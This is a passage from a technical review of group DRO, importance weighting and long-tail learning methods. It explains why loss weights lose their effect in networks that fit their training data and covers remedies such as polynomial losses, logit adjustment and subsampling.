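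If the loss is not convex, there may be no weights that make weighted training choose the same model as group DRO. Suppose three models have losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two groups. Group DRO chooses the third, because its worst-group loss is 0.6 and the others' is 1. With weights w and 1 − w, the first two have weighted losses of 1 − w and w, one of which is always at most 0.5. The third always has a weighted loss of 0.6, so weighted training never chooses it. (The paper's counterexample gives the same two values, 0.6 and 1, for a pair of loss curves.) Convexity rules out this example because averaging the first two models' parameters would give a model with a loss of at most 0.5 on both groups.

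Even when the right weights exist, they depend on the solution to the group DRO problem, so finding them is as hard as solving it. Weights based on group size are a guess that fails when the smallest group is not the hardest.

### Groups whose loss cannot fall

Group DRO, like joint DRO, can give too much weight to data with noisy labels, because the noise keeps a group's loss high however much weight the group gets. A group's weight grows exponentially with the sum of its past losses, so a group whose loss stays higher than the others' eventually gets almost all the weight. For example, with two groups and η_q = 0.01, if the noisier group's loss is always 0.5 higher, that group has more than 99 per cent of the weight after 2,000 steps.

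*Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) reproduced this failure with a linear classifier and three groups that all followed the same rule. When 20 per cent of the training labels in one of the two large groups were flipped, group DRO trained only on that group. The paper's alternative, common gradient descent, favours the group whose gradient most reduces the average loss over all groups. It cut the worst-group test loss from 0.35 to 0.25. On Waterbirds it reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9 per cent, compared with 85.0 for the paper's own run of group DRO. The original group DRO experiments had reported 91.4, so the evidence for the new method is stronger in the noisy simulation than on the standard benchmark.

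Another reply is to replace each group's loss with its regret, the amount by which the loss exceeds the lowest achievable for that group. Suppose the lowest achievable losses are 0.50 in a noisy group and 0.10 in a clean one. Model A has losses of 0.50 and 0.45 on these groups respectively, and model B has 0.55 and 0.12. Group DRO selects A because its worst loss is 0.50 and B's is 0.55, although A is only slightly better on the noisy group and far worse on the clean one. Minimising the largest regret selects B, because B's largest regret is 0.05 and A's is 0.35. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) constructs a similar case, with worst regrets of 0.21 for DRO and 0.03 for its own method. It also gives an example where DRO arguably strikes the better balance.

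Minimising regret helps mainly when the noise differs between groups. In *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024), four methods had similar worst-case regrets on the original data, but group DRO's rose fastest as the noise became more uneven. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) tested another regret-based method on CelebA. It did slightly worse than group DRO on the clean data, but better after noise was added unevenly. Calculating regret requires the lowest achievable loss, which is unknown, and estimating it usually means fitting an extra model to each group. That estimate would be poor for a group of 56 images.

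Losses can also differ for reasons unrelated to noise. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, trained speech recognisers with languages as the groups. The standard loss for this task, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), tends to be higher for longer recordings. Spanish had many long recordings, so it received a large weight even though it was among the languages the models recognised best. Group DRO raised the error on the worst language in seven of 14 settings and the average error in all 14.

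The modified method changes group DRO in two ways. Each batch contains about the same total length of audio from one language, and the exponent in the weight update becomes η_q L_g/(q_g + α), so a group that already has a large weight gains more slowly. If two losses stay at 2 and 3, group DRO's weights tend to 0 and 1, while the modified method's weights settle at 0.3 and 0.7 when α = 0.5. The modified method had the lowest worst-language error in all 14 settings, up to 47 per cent below ordinary training. In one set of six languages, the worst error was 90.0 per cent with ordinary training, 62.2 with group DRO and 57.5 with the modified method. Without the change to the exponent, it rose to 102.1 per cent (extra characters can push this measure above 100). These results are good evidence that the original update was at fault and that the objective can help once the losses are comparable.

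### Very small groups

A penalty and a size adjustment reduce overfitting, but neither works well when a group is too small. In another simulation by Piratla and colleagues, two groups had 499 examples each and a third had two. The best classifier for one of the large groups lay between the best classifiers for the other two groups. Group DRO gave half its weight to the two examples in the smallest group. Common gradient descent reached a similar compromise by training mostly on the large middle group, and its worst-group loss was 0.59, compared with 0.77 for group DRO.

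Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, instead splits the training data, using one part to train the network's features and the other to retrain its final layer. The final layer then learns from examples that the features have not already fitted, so the losses on those examples still indicate which groups the model does badly on. Nguyen reports results that compare favourably with group DRO on standard image and text tasks.

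Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested a much harsher setting, which they consider realistic for medicine. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with eight in each minority group, and 200 validation images, with two in each minority group. They applied group DRO to networks that ERM had already biased. The most consistent method in their comparison was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which edits images until the network changes its prediction. If a human expert or a trusted model judges that the true class is unchanged, the edited image joins the training data under its original label. This adds examples to the small groups, which reweighting cannot do, but it requires an expert or trusted model to judge the edited images.

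They also conclude that tuning is unreliable with so few minority images. If a group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem in the original Waterbirds experiments because they could balance the backgrounds in the validation set. They warn that tuning on skewed validation data might be noisier.

### Inferring the groups

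Labelling every training example is expensive and requires knowing which attributes matter, but the labels need not be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups instead of four. Robust training on these groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9 per cent on the original four, compared with 86.7 per cent when it used gender and 37.8 per cent under ERM.

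*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) does not use group labels in the training set. It first trains a network by ERM for a limited number of passes and collects the training examples that the network gets wrong. It then trains a second network on all the data, repeating each of those examples a fixed number of times. The first round of training must stop early, because a network that fits every training example leaves no errors to collect. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

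| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR DRO | no | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | yes | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Just Train Twice closed about three quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO, averaged over the datasets, though only half of it on MultiNLI. The CivilComments result provides little evidence about groups, because balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well there as group DRO.

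The errors identify groups only roughly. On Waterbirds they included 87.5 per cent of the waterbirds on land, but four fifths of the collected examples came from other groups. The mix of groups seems to matter more than the particular examples, since replacing each collected example with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. Updating the collection less often also helped, as Liu and colleagues got 77.1 per cent accuracy when they updated it every ten passes and 88.6 per cent when they updated it every 50. CVaR DRO in effect updates its set of high-loss examples at every step, which may explain why it did so much worse. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that all such two-stage methods depend on the first stage, which can overfit or infer the wrong groups.

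The saving in labels is also smaller than it appears, because all the figures in the last table come from settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7 to 62.5 per cent on Waterbirds and from 81.1 to 40.6 per cent on CelebA. Both results are below those of plain ERM tuned with group labels, so on these two datasets tuning with group labels helped more than the second round of training.

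Relatively few labels may be enough for this purpose. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, 119 images, the method still reached 86.9 per cent, but with a twentieth it dropped to 76.0. Newer methods still need group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) penalises a network for encoding spurious features, and reports the highest worst-group accuracy in its comparison on Waterbirds and CelebA. It selected the final version of every method, including those designed to work without group labels, by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels to calculate.

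## Why do weights lose their effect in networks that fit all their training data?

Weights cannot improve the training loss of a network that already fits every training example. But many different networks fit the data this well, and weights might influence which one training reaches. Byrd and Lipton tested whether they do.

### Class weights from 256:1 to 1:256

They trained a convolutional network, a standard type of image network, to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They compared equal weights with 16 other weightings, which multiplied the loss for either cats or dogs by 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. For each weighting, they trained networks from nine random starting points for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They counted how often the networks answered "dog" on test images of cats and dogs, on images from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes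 and on random noise.

Early in training, networks with a higher relative weight on dogs classified more images as dogs. The differences shrank as training continued, and by the end the predictions had no clear relation to the weights on any of the three kinds of image. Test accuracy on cats and dogs was between 80 and 85 per cent for every weighting.

The networks also largely agreed on individual images. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over the nine starting points for each of the 17 weightings, and on average 82 per cent of these votes agreed about a test image. Networks with the same weighting but different starting points agreed 78 per cent of the time. The two figures are not comparable, because a majority vote removes much of the randomness that lowers agreement between single runs, so they do not show that the weights matter no more than the random start. With only two possible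 answers, agreement also cannot fall below about half. The share of "dog" answers is better evidence that the effect faded.

Byrd and Lipton then varied the set-up using dropout, which switches off random units during training; batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network for each batch; and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

| Set-up | Effect of class weights after long training |
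|---|---|
| Convolutional network, ordinary gradient descent or Adam | no clear effect |
| 5 per cent of labels in each class flipped | very little |
| L2 penalty | some remains |
| Dropout | no clear effect |
| Residual network (a deeper type) with batch normalisation | some remains |
| Residual network without batch normalisation | fades |
| BERT, a pretrained language model, detecting paraphrases | fades, but takes over 100 epochs |

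The weights still had very little effect with flipped labels, when the network could fit every example in the sample but no classifier was right about every case in the population. This matters because a nearly correct model could otherwise explain the small effect. Cats and dogs are distinct enough for a flexible network to be close to a correct model, and Shimodaira's result already implies that correct models don't need weights.

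How long the weights' effect takes to fade matters in practice because people usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four epochs, before the effect is gone. In a test with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, weighting one class more heavily improved accuracy measured with the same weights, but this benefit faded over as many as 200 epochs. Lipton and colleagues trained for only ten epochs in their CIFAR-10 experiments on label shift.

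Removing examples had a more lasting effect than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the networks predicted the other class more often, and weighting the loss to compensate did not correct this.

All these weights depended only on the class, so the experiments concern label shift, not covariate shift. The main experiment tested whether weights influence a network, but its source and target had the same class frequencies, so there was no shift for the weights to correct.

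### What a weight is worth

Write the two labels as y = 1 and y = −1, and let f(x) be the model's output, whose sign is the prediction. The margin m = y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the model's confidence. The exponential loss is e^(−m), and the logistic loss used in most classifiers is almost the same when m is large. For a weight w,

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}$$

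A weight of w therefore has the same effect on the loss as lowering the margin by log w, which is about 5.5 for w = 256. At a margin of 5, this weight raises the loss from 0.007 to 1.7. At a margin of 500, increasing the network's output by about 1 per cent offsets the weight.

A weight moves the decision boundary less as the classifier's slope grows, as an example with two training points shows. Suppose a positive example is at x = 1, a negative one is at x = −1, and f(x) = θx + b. With equal weights, the boundary is at 0. If the positive example has a weight of 256, the best intercept for a given slope is b = ½ log 256 ≈ 2.8, which puts the boundary at −2.8/θ. The boundary is at −0.55, more than halfway to the negative example, when the slope is 5, and at −0.0055 when the slope is 500.

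Gradient descent keeps increasing the slope because a larger slope always lowers the loss once both points are on the correct side. Starting from zero with very small steps, the margins after time t (the step size times the number of steps) are log(1 + 512t) for the positive example and log(1 + 2t) for the negative one.

| Time t | Weighted training loss | Margin, positive | Margin, negative | Boundary |
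|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 6.2 | 1.1 | −0.70 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10.8 | 5.3 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 15.4 | 9.9 | −0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 20.1 | 14.5 | −0.16 |

The gap between the two margins settles at 5.5 while both margins keep growing, so the boundary drifts back towards 0. The drift is so slow that the boundary would not come within 0.01 of 0 until t is about 10^119.

This also suggests why the L2 penalty and dropout had different effects. The penalty stops the parameters from growing, so the 5.5 units remain a noticeable part of the margin, whereas dropout does not limit their size. But the penalty then determines how much the weights count. In the two-point example, the boundary is at −0.55 if the slope stops at 5 and at −0.28 if it stops at 10, although the target distribution is the same. Byrd and Lipton object that practitioners should not have to tune a penalty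 to get the right effect from a weight. They could not explain the effect of batch normalisation, since the last layer's parameters still became large.

### Convergence to the maximum-margin separator

The two-point example is a special case of a theorem by Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, which prompted Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Suppose a linear classifier θ·x can separate the two classes in the training data. With the logistic loss and small enough steps, gradient descent from any starting point then gives

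$$\theta(t)=\hat\theta\,\log t+\rho(t)$$

where t now counts steps. For almost all datasets the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so the direction of θ(t) approaches that of θ̂. This is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. It emerges because e^(−m) falls so quickly that, as the outputs grow, the examples with the smallest margins account for almost the entire gradient.

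The maximum-margin separator does not depend on the weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple argument for whole-number weights. Weighting an example by 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies of a point do not change which boundary is farthest from the nearest point. The weights affect only the remainder, as the intercept did in the two-point example. Deleting examples can change the separator, because it can remove the points nearest the boundary. This fits the lasting effect of subsampling in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

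The theorem matters most when the inputs have more dimensions than there are examples. Infinitely many directions then classify the training data correctly, but only some generalise well, as the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), the same bias holds for deep linear networks trained on the exponential loss. For nonlinear networks, Soudry and colleagues prove it only when training adjusts a single layer and units eventually stop switching between active and inactive.

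Convergence to this separator cannot fully explain Byrd and Lipton's results. In a test by Soudry and colleagues, Adam fitted the training data but did not converge to the maximum-margin separator, yet the effect of class weights also faded under Adam. The log w argument is more general, since it requires only that the outputs become large.

### The same fit under squared loss

The squared loss is lowest at a finite output, so nothing grows without limit. In linear models, the weights drop out for a different reason. Suppose there are more dimensions than examples and no training input is a linear combination of the others. A gradient step of size η on the weighted loss changes θ by

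$$-\eta\sum_i w_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

The gradient of the weighted loss is a linear combination of the training inputs, whatever the weights. If θ starts at zero, it therefore remains such a combination throughout training, and only one such combination fits all the labels. With small enough steps, training reaches this θ under any positive weights. It is also the minimum-norm fit, the shortest θ that fits the data, because any other fit differs from it by a vector perpendicular to every training input, and adding that vector increases the length.

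For example, let the inputs be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), both with the label 3. The minimum-norm fit is θ = (1, 1, 2). If the second example has 100 times the weight of the first, training fits the second one quickly and passes close to (0, 1.5, 1.5), which predicts only 1.5 for the first. It then moves slowly to (1, 1, 2). With the weights swapped, it passes close to (1.5, 0, 1.5) and also ends at (1, 1, 2). Stopping early would keep some of the weights' effect.

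From a starting point other than zero, the final fit depends on where training began, but still not on the weights.

### What weights still change

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended the theory to weighted losses. For linearly separable data, they proved that all weights between 1/M and M lead to the same maximum-margin direction. After t steps, the distance from that direction is at most of order

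$$\frac{\log n+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\|\,w)+M}{\gamma^*\log t}$$

Here γ* is the largest achievable distance between the boundary and the nearest example, p* gives each example's share in determining the maximum-margin separator, and w contains the weights, rescaled to sum to 1. The divergence is small if the heavily weighted examples are those nearest the boundary, so such weights should speed up convergence.

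The bound supports only a moderate emphasis on these examples. Suppose two of 1,000 examples determine the separator equally. With equal weights, the bound's numerator is 14.1. Giving those two examples four times the weight of the others lowers it to 13.7, but giving them 100 times the weight raises it to 18.7, because M increases. In a two-dimensional simulation by Xu and colleagues, weighting examples by the inverse of their margin sped up training.

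Their second result bounds the error on the target for a network with H layers. Apart from a smaller term, the bound is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{p_t(x_i)}{p_s(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1[\bar m_i<\gamma]\;+\;\frac{C}{\gamma\,H^{(H-1)/2}}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[(p_t/p_s)^2\big]}{n}}$$

where m̄ᵢ is the margin of example i after dividing the parameters by their norm, C is the largest size of an input, and γ can be any positive number. The second term again contains the mean squared importance weight, so a value of 4 doubles it. The weights used in training do not appear in the formula, and they can help only by changing the margins. During a limited number of steps, they can give larger margins to examples that are common in the target. Even then, a lower bound on the error does not guarantee a lower error, and the experiments used a network with five hidden units.

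Xu and colleagues also considered methods that learn the weights together with the classifier. They conjectured that such weights become equal as training continues, and this happened in their simulation.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains the early effect with a simplified network trained on squared loss, in which each training example's features are free parameters. Suppose half the classes have R times as many examples as the rest. Without weights, the network first learns to tell the common classes apart, then to separate common classes from rare ones, and finally to tell the rare classes apart. Measured from the start of training, the last step takes √R times as long to complete as the first. With weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency, this ratio is at most √2. For R = 10, weighting cuts the ratio from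 3.2 to 1.13, and the final fit is the same.

A small network trained on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples and two with ten, learned in a similar order. Without weights, the network separated the common classes by step 40 and the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70, and accuracy on test images of the rare classes also rose earlier. The experiment used weights inversely proportional to frequency, without the square root used in the theory, so it supports the theory only in general terms.

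### Weights that change during training

DRO recalculates its weights as the model changes, so a result about fixed weights does not automatically apply to it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) therefore covers every method that weights the training examples at each step and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. This class, which the paper calls generalised reweighting, includes importance weighting, group DRO, and DRO with CVaR or chi-squared sets.

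For linear models with squared loss, the earlier argument applies almost unchanged. Each step is still a combination of the training inputs, even if the weights change between steps. Any such method that drives the training loss to zero therefore reaches the same fit as ERM from the same starting point. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

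The proof that the training loss reaches zero assumes that each example's weight converges to a positive value. Group DRO meets this condition if the losses fall fast enough for their sums over time to remain finite. It does not if one group's loss stays above the others', as with the noisy groups discussed earlier. CVaR gives zero weight to all but the highest-loss examples, so its weights need not converge to positive values either. If the loss still reaches zero on every example, the squared-loss result holds.

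For linear classifiers with the logistic loss, weights that settle at positive values again lead to the maximum-margin separator. In the very wide networks that Zhai and colleagues consider, each parameter moves so little during training that the network behaves almost like a linear model in its parameters. With squared loss, the difference between the reweighted and ERM networks' predictions then shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4, so halving this bound requires a network 16 times as wide.

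This proof does not extend to the logistic loss without a penalty, because the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation no longer holds. The theorems for nonlinear networks therefore do not cover the setting of Byrd and Lipton's main experiment.

A weak L2 penalty makes the parameters converge but does little to restore the effect of the weights. If a sufficiently wide penalised network reaches a squared training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order √ε. In the six-digit experiment, a penalty coefficient of 0.1 still gave the same parameters for all three methods. With a coefficient of 10, the parameters differed, but the training loss no longer reached zero. These results are consistent with group DRO's need for strong regularisation on CelebA.

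### Where the assumptions fail

The limit theorems describe training that continues forever, but real training stops far from that limit. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, to a training loss of 0.00003. At that loss, the smallest margins are at most about 10, and a weight of 256 is still equivalent to a margin difference of about 5.5 (ln 256). The limit alone therefore does not explain why Byrd and Lipton's weights lost their effect within 1,000 epochs.

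Weights may lose their effect partly because the networks make very confident predictions on test images. Shifting the output by a few units changes only the predictions whose outputs are close to zero. In the same CIFAR-10 run, the validation error was 8.9 per cent and the average validation loss was 1.18. If nearly all the loss came from the misclassified images, it averaged about 13 on each, so many of their outputs were much too far from zero for such a shift to change the prediction. Byrd and Lipton's networks, trained on a different task, may have behaved the same way.

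Separability is a more realistic assumption for large networks, but it does not always hold. Xu and colleagues show that when no linear classifier can separate part of the training data, the weights permanently affect the solution on that part. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reports that earlier work found larger models respond less to loss weights than smaller ones, as expected if larger models separate the data more easily.

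The assumption that the network is very wide is the most doubtful of the three. A network whose parameters barely move learns almost no new features, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results for such networks may not transfer to others. The theory does not explain, for example, Group DRO's 17-point gain on Waterbirds under ordinary settings. The title of Zhai and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong as a description of practice.

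The theory also requires weights that are bounded away from zero. As w approaches zero, log w falls without limit, and a weight of exactly zero removes the example from training. Fang and colleagues' large gains on mislabelled images are consistent with the theory if their method gave many of the mislabelled images weights near zero. Such weighting works more like subsampling than like weighting one class 256 times as heavily as another.

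Replications have so far added little on covariate shift. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment with three random starts, 500 epochs and weights up to 128:1. The share of images classified as dogs converged to one half after about 230 epochs for every weighting. L2 preserved some of the weights' effect and dropout did not, but L2 made no difference when the numbers of cats and dogs were unequal. To test covariate shift, Vo merged cats with dogs and cars with trucks, trained the network to distinguish animals from vehicles, and changed the proportions within each category. Validation accuracy was about 50 per cent with or without weights, and even without any shift. Networks normally do well on this task, so the result probably reflects a fault in the experiment.

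Losing the effect of the weights does harm only if the unweighted solution is bad for the target. Wang and colleagues prove that it can be, using an example in which the data form two high-dimensional clusters, one much rarer than the other in training but equally common in the target. The maximum-margin separator then has a target error of at least one in eight. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the exponential tail of the loss function rather than the size of the model. With such a tail, a weight shifts an example's margin by only the weight's logarithm.

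## What restores the effect of weighting in deep networks?

The effect of class weights fades in long training because the logistic loss has an exponential tail and the network can fit every example. A modeller can respond by changing the loss's tail, building the class frequencies into the network's outputs, discarding part of the data, or reweighting only the network's last layer.

### Losses with a polynomial tail

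Wang and colleagues replace the exponential tail with a power of the margin. In their experiments, the loss follows a scaled logistic curve up to a margin of 1 and equals m^(−α) beyond it. For a weight w,

$$w\,m^{-\alpha}=\left(\frac{m}{w^{1/\alpha}}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

The weight therefore divides the margin by w^(1/α), whereas under the exponential loss it subtracts log w from the margin. With α = 1 and w = 256, a weighted example must have a margin 256 times that of an unweighted example to have the same loss, however large the margins are.

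For linearly separable data, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to the direction that minimises Σwᵢ/mᵢ^α among parameter vectors of length 1 that classify every training example correctly, so the direction depends on the weights. In the earlier example, there is a positive point at 1 and a negative point at −1. If the positive point has a weight of 256 and α = 1, its margin settles at about 6.3 times the negative point's. The boundary then stays at −0.73 however long training continues, whereas under the logistic loss it drifted back to 0.

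The factor of 6.3 is the cube root of 256. The slope of w/m has magnitude w/m², so each margin grows at a rate proportional to w/m² and is therefore proportional to (wt)^(1/3) after a long time t. The cube root also explains why the correct importance weights can be too small. Suppose the inputs form two high-dimensional clusters, with ten majority examples for every minority example. The examples are almost perpendicular, so each contributes to the direction of θ roughly in proportion to the cube root of its weight. A weight of 10, the unbiased choice for a balanced target, gives each minority example 2.2 times the contribution of a majority example, but the majority as a whole still contributes 4.6 times as much as the minority. The two groups contribute equally when the weight is 1,000.

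Wang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for α = 1. If the majority is τ times as large as the minority and the weight is within a factor of two of τ³, the target error tends to zero in settings where the maximum-margin separator's error is at least 1/8. An unbiased estimate of the target loss helps little once the training loss is close to zero. The proof requires the input dimension to exceed the cube of the number of examples, so the third power is only a rough guide for real networks.

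To test the loss under label shift, they trained on cats and dogs in a ratio of 10 to 1 and tested on equal numbers of each. To test it under subpopulation shift, they trained on 2 per cent of CelebA, with groups of 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 images, and tested on groups of equal size. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent over ten runs with α = 1. The larger weights are the unbiased ones raised to the power 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA.

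| Training | Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | Cats and dogs, polynomial | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 60.5 | 56.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| Unbiased weights | 57.8 | 60.4 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| Larger weights | 57.4 | 63.0 | 78.7 | 82.7 |
| Unbiased weights, early stopping | 62.5 | 63.4 | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| Larger weights, early stopping | 61.2 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 85.9 |

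In the first three rows, the networks fit every training example. Weights raise accuracy by 2 to 7 points under the polynomial loss but give no useful gain under cross-entropy (the logistic loss for any number of classes). This is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence for the method. Without weights, the polynomial loss is worse than cross-entropy, so part of the gain only offsets this deficit. Weighted cross-entropy with early stopping also does about as well as the polynomial loss trained to the end on cats and dogs, and better on CelebA.

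### Logit adjustment

A classifier with several classes produces one number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest. Trained by cross-entropy, the logits f_y(x) estimate log P(y|x) up to a constant. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, correct them for class frequency. They aim for a low balanced error, the average of the error rates of the individual classes, which is also the error on a target where all classes are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the best prediction for that target is the class with the largest P(y|x)/P(y). The adjusted classifier therefore predicts

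$$\arg\max_y\;f_y(x)-\tau\log\pi_y$$

where π_y is the frequency of class y in the source and τ is normally 1. Suppose a class makes up 1 per cent of the source and the network gives it a probability of 5 per cent for some input. The ratio is 5 for this class and 0.96 for everything else, so the adjusted classifier predicts the rare class.

This is importance weighting for label shift, applied to the predictions instead of the training losses. Training cannot undo the correction because it is applied afterwards. But it works only if the network's probabilities are reasonable, and networks trained for a long time are often far too confident. A correction of log 100 ≈ 4.6 does not change the predicted class if the logits differ by 50. Menon and colleagues therefore allow τ to be tuned.

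They also put the adjustment inside the loss, by training f_y(x) + τ log π_y with cross-entropy and predicting from f_y(x) alone. With τ = 1 and two classes, the loss on a rare example with margin m becomes log(1 + r e^(−m)), where r is the ratio of the common class's frequency to the rare one's. When m is large, this is close to r e^(−m), which is also approximately the loss of an example with weight r. The two methods differ early in training, when margins are near zero. At m = 0 with r = 100, weighting multiplies the example's gradient by 100, but the adjustment roughly doubles it, because the slope of the adjusted loss never exceeds 1. The adjustment therefore avoids the very large steps that weights can cause.

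The table gives balanced error in per cent. The datasets are long-tailed, meaning a few classes are common and many are rare. In the two CIFAR sets, the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.2 | 61.6 | 53.1 | 38.7 |
| Adjustment after training, τ = 1 | 22.6 | 58.2 | 49.7 | 34.0 |
| Adjustment after training, best τ | 19.1 | 57.9 | 49.6 | 33.8 |
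| Adjustment in the loss, τ = 1 | 22.3 | 56.1 | 48.9 | 33.6 |

Adjusting a network after training achieves most of the improvement, so much of ERM's balanced error on these datasets comes from where it puts the boundaries between classes. The remaining error may be harder to remove. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, a 2023 paper on fine-tuning large pretrained models, points out that the adjustment assumes label shift. Even if that assumption is true of the populations, a handful of training images may represent a rare class badly.

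*Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the source class frequencies in the correction with the trained model's average predicted probability for each class. Adding this change to ten existing methods raised accuracy on ImageNet and iNaturalist by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Correcting twice does more harm than using slightly wrong frequencies. In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), combining logit adjustment with class-balanced sampling on CIFAR-100 raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1 to 31.4 per cent, but lowered it on the most common ones from 62.4 to 48.7 and overall from 47.2 to 45.0.

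### Terms that act early and terms that last

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine three kinds of correction in one loss, which they call the vector-scaling loss. For two classes it is

$$\omega_y\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\iota_y}\,e^{-\Delta_y m}\big)$$

Here ω is an ordinary weight, ι is an additive term like the one in logit adjustment, and Δ multiplies the margin m. For large margins the loss is close to exp(log ω + ι − Δm). The weight and the additive term shift the exponent by a constant, which matters less as m grows, but Δ changes its slope. Kini and colleagues prove that for linearly separable data, as the limit on the size of the parameters increases, the best classifier approaches one that depends on Δ but not on ω or ι. Its smallest margin in the rare class (+) is Δ₋/Δ₊ times its smallest margin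 in the common class (−). In the two-point example, Δ₊ = ¼ and Δ₋ = 1 put the boundary at −0.6 permanently.

Δ₊ has to be the smaller of the two to favour the rare class in the end, but this weakens that class's gradient at the start. When the network's output is zero, the gradient is proportional to ωΔσ(ι), where σ is the logistic function, so a Δ₊ of ¼ cuts the rare class's gradient to a quarter. The additive term ι can compensate for this. If the rare class makes up 10 per cent of the data, the logit-adjustment values make its initial gradient per example nine times the common class's, and it is still 2.25 times as large when Δ₊ is ¼.

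| Term | At the start of training | After long training on separable data |
|---|---|---|
| Weight ω, larger for the rare class | favours the rare class | no effect |
| Additive term ι, larger for the rare class | favours the rare class | no effect |
| Multiplier Δ, smaller for the rare class | favours the common class | favours the rare class |

An experiment on long-tailed CIFAR-10 followed this pattern. A network trained with multipliers alone reached about 93 per cent training accuracy after 200 epochs. Including additive terms raised this to about 97 per cent and improved balanced test accuracy. After 300 epochs, the two networks had nearly the same balanced accuracy.

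The benchmark results fit the theory less well. Weights and additive terms have the same limit in theory, but their results differed widely on long-tailed CIFAR-10. Cross-entropy reached a balanced accuracy of 71.9 per cent without weights and 72.6 with them, while logit adjustment, which uses additive terms, reached 80.8. These networks were probably still far from the limit. The full vector-scaling loss improved on logit adjustment by less than one point in each of four tests. It was very unlikely to do worse, because it includes logit adjustment as a special case and Kini and colleagues tuned it on the test set.

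The multipliers made more difference on Waterbirds, where Kini and colleagues gave each group its own terms and trained for 300 epochs. Worst-group accuracy was 68.1 per cent with cross-entropy, 70.1 with additive terms alone, 75.4 with multipliers alone and 76.7 with both. Group DRO reached 75.2 in the same set-up and 79.9 with the multipliers added. Sagawa and colleagues had reached 84.6 with group DRO and a strong penalty, so it still seems more effective to prevent the network from fitting every example than to correct a network that does.

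No formula gives the right multipliers for a deep network. Wang and colleagues tuned the vector-scaling loss for cats and dogs within roughly the published range and got 58.6 per cent accuracy, lower than with unweighted cross-entropy. A wider search raised this to 69.3 per cent, higher than logit adjustment (66.9) and their own loss (67.3), which also needed tuning.

### Discarding majority examples

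Subsampling discards examples from the larger classes or groups until all are the same size. It aims at the same balanced distribution as upweighting the minority. If a model cannot fit all the data, weighting should usually be better because it uses every example. But if a network fits all the data, the maximum-margin separator depends only on which examples are present, not on their weights, so subsampling can change it.

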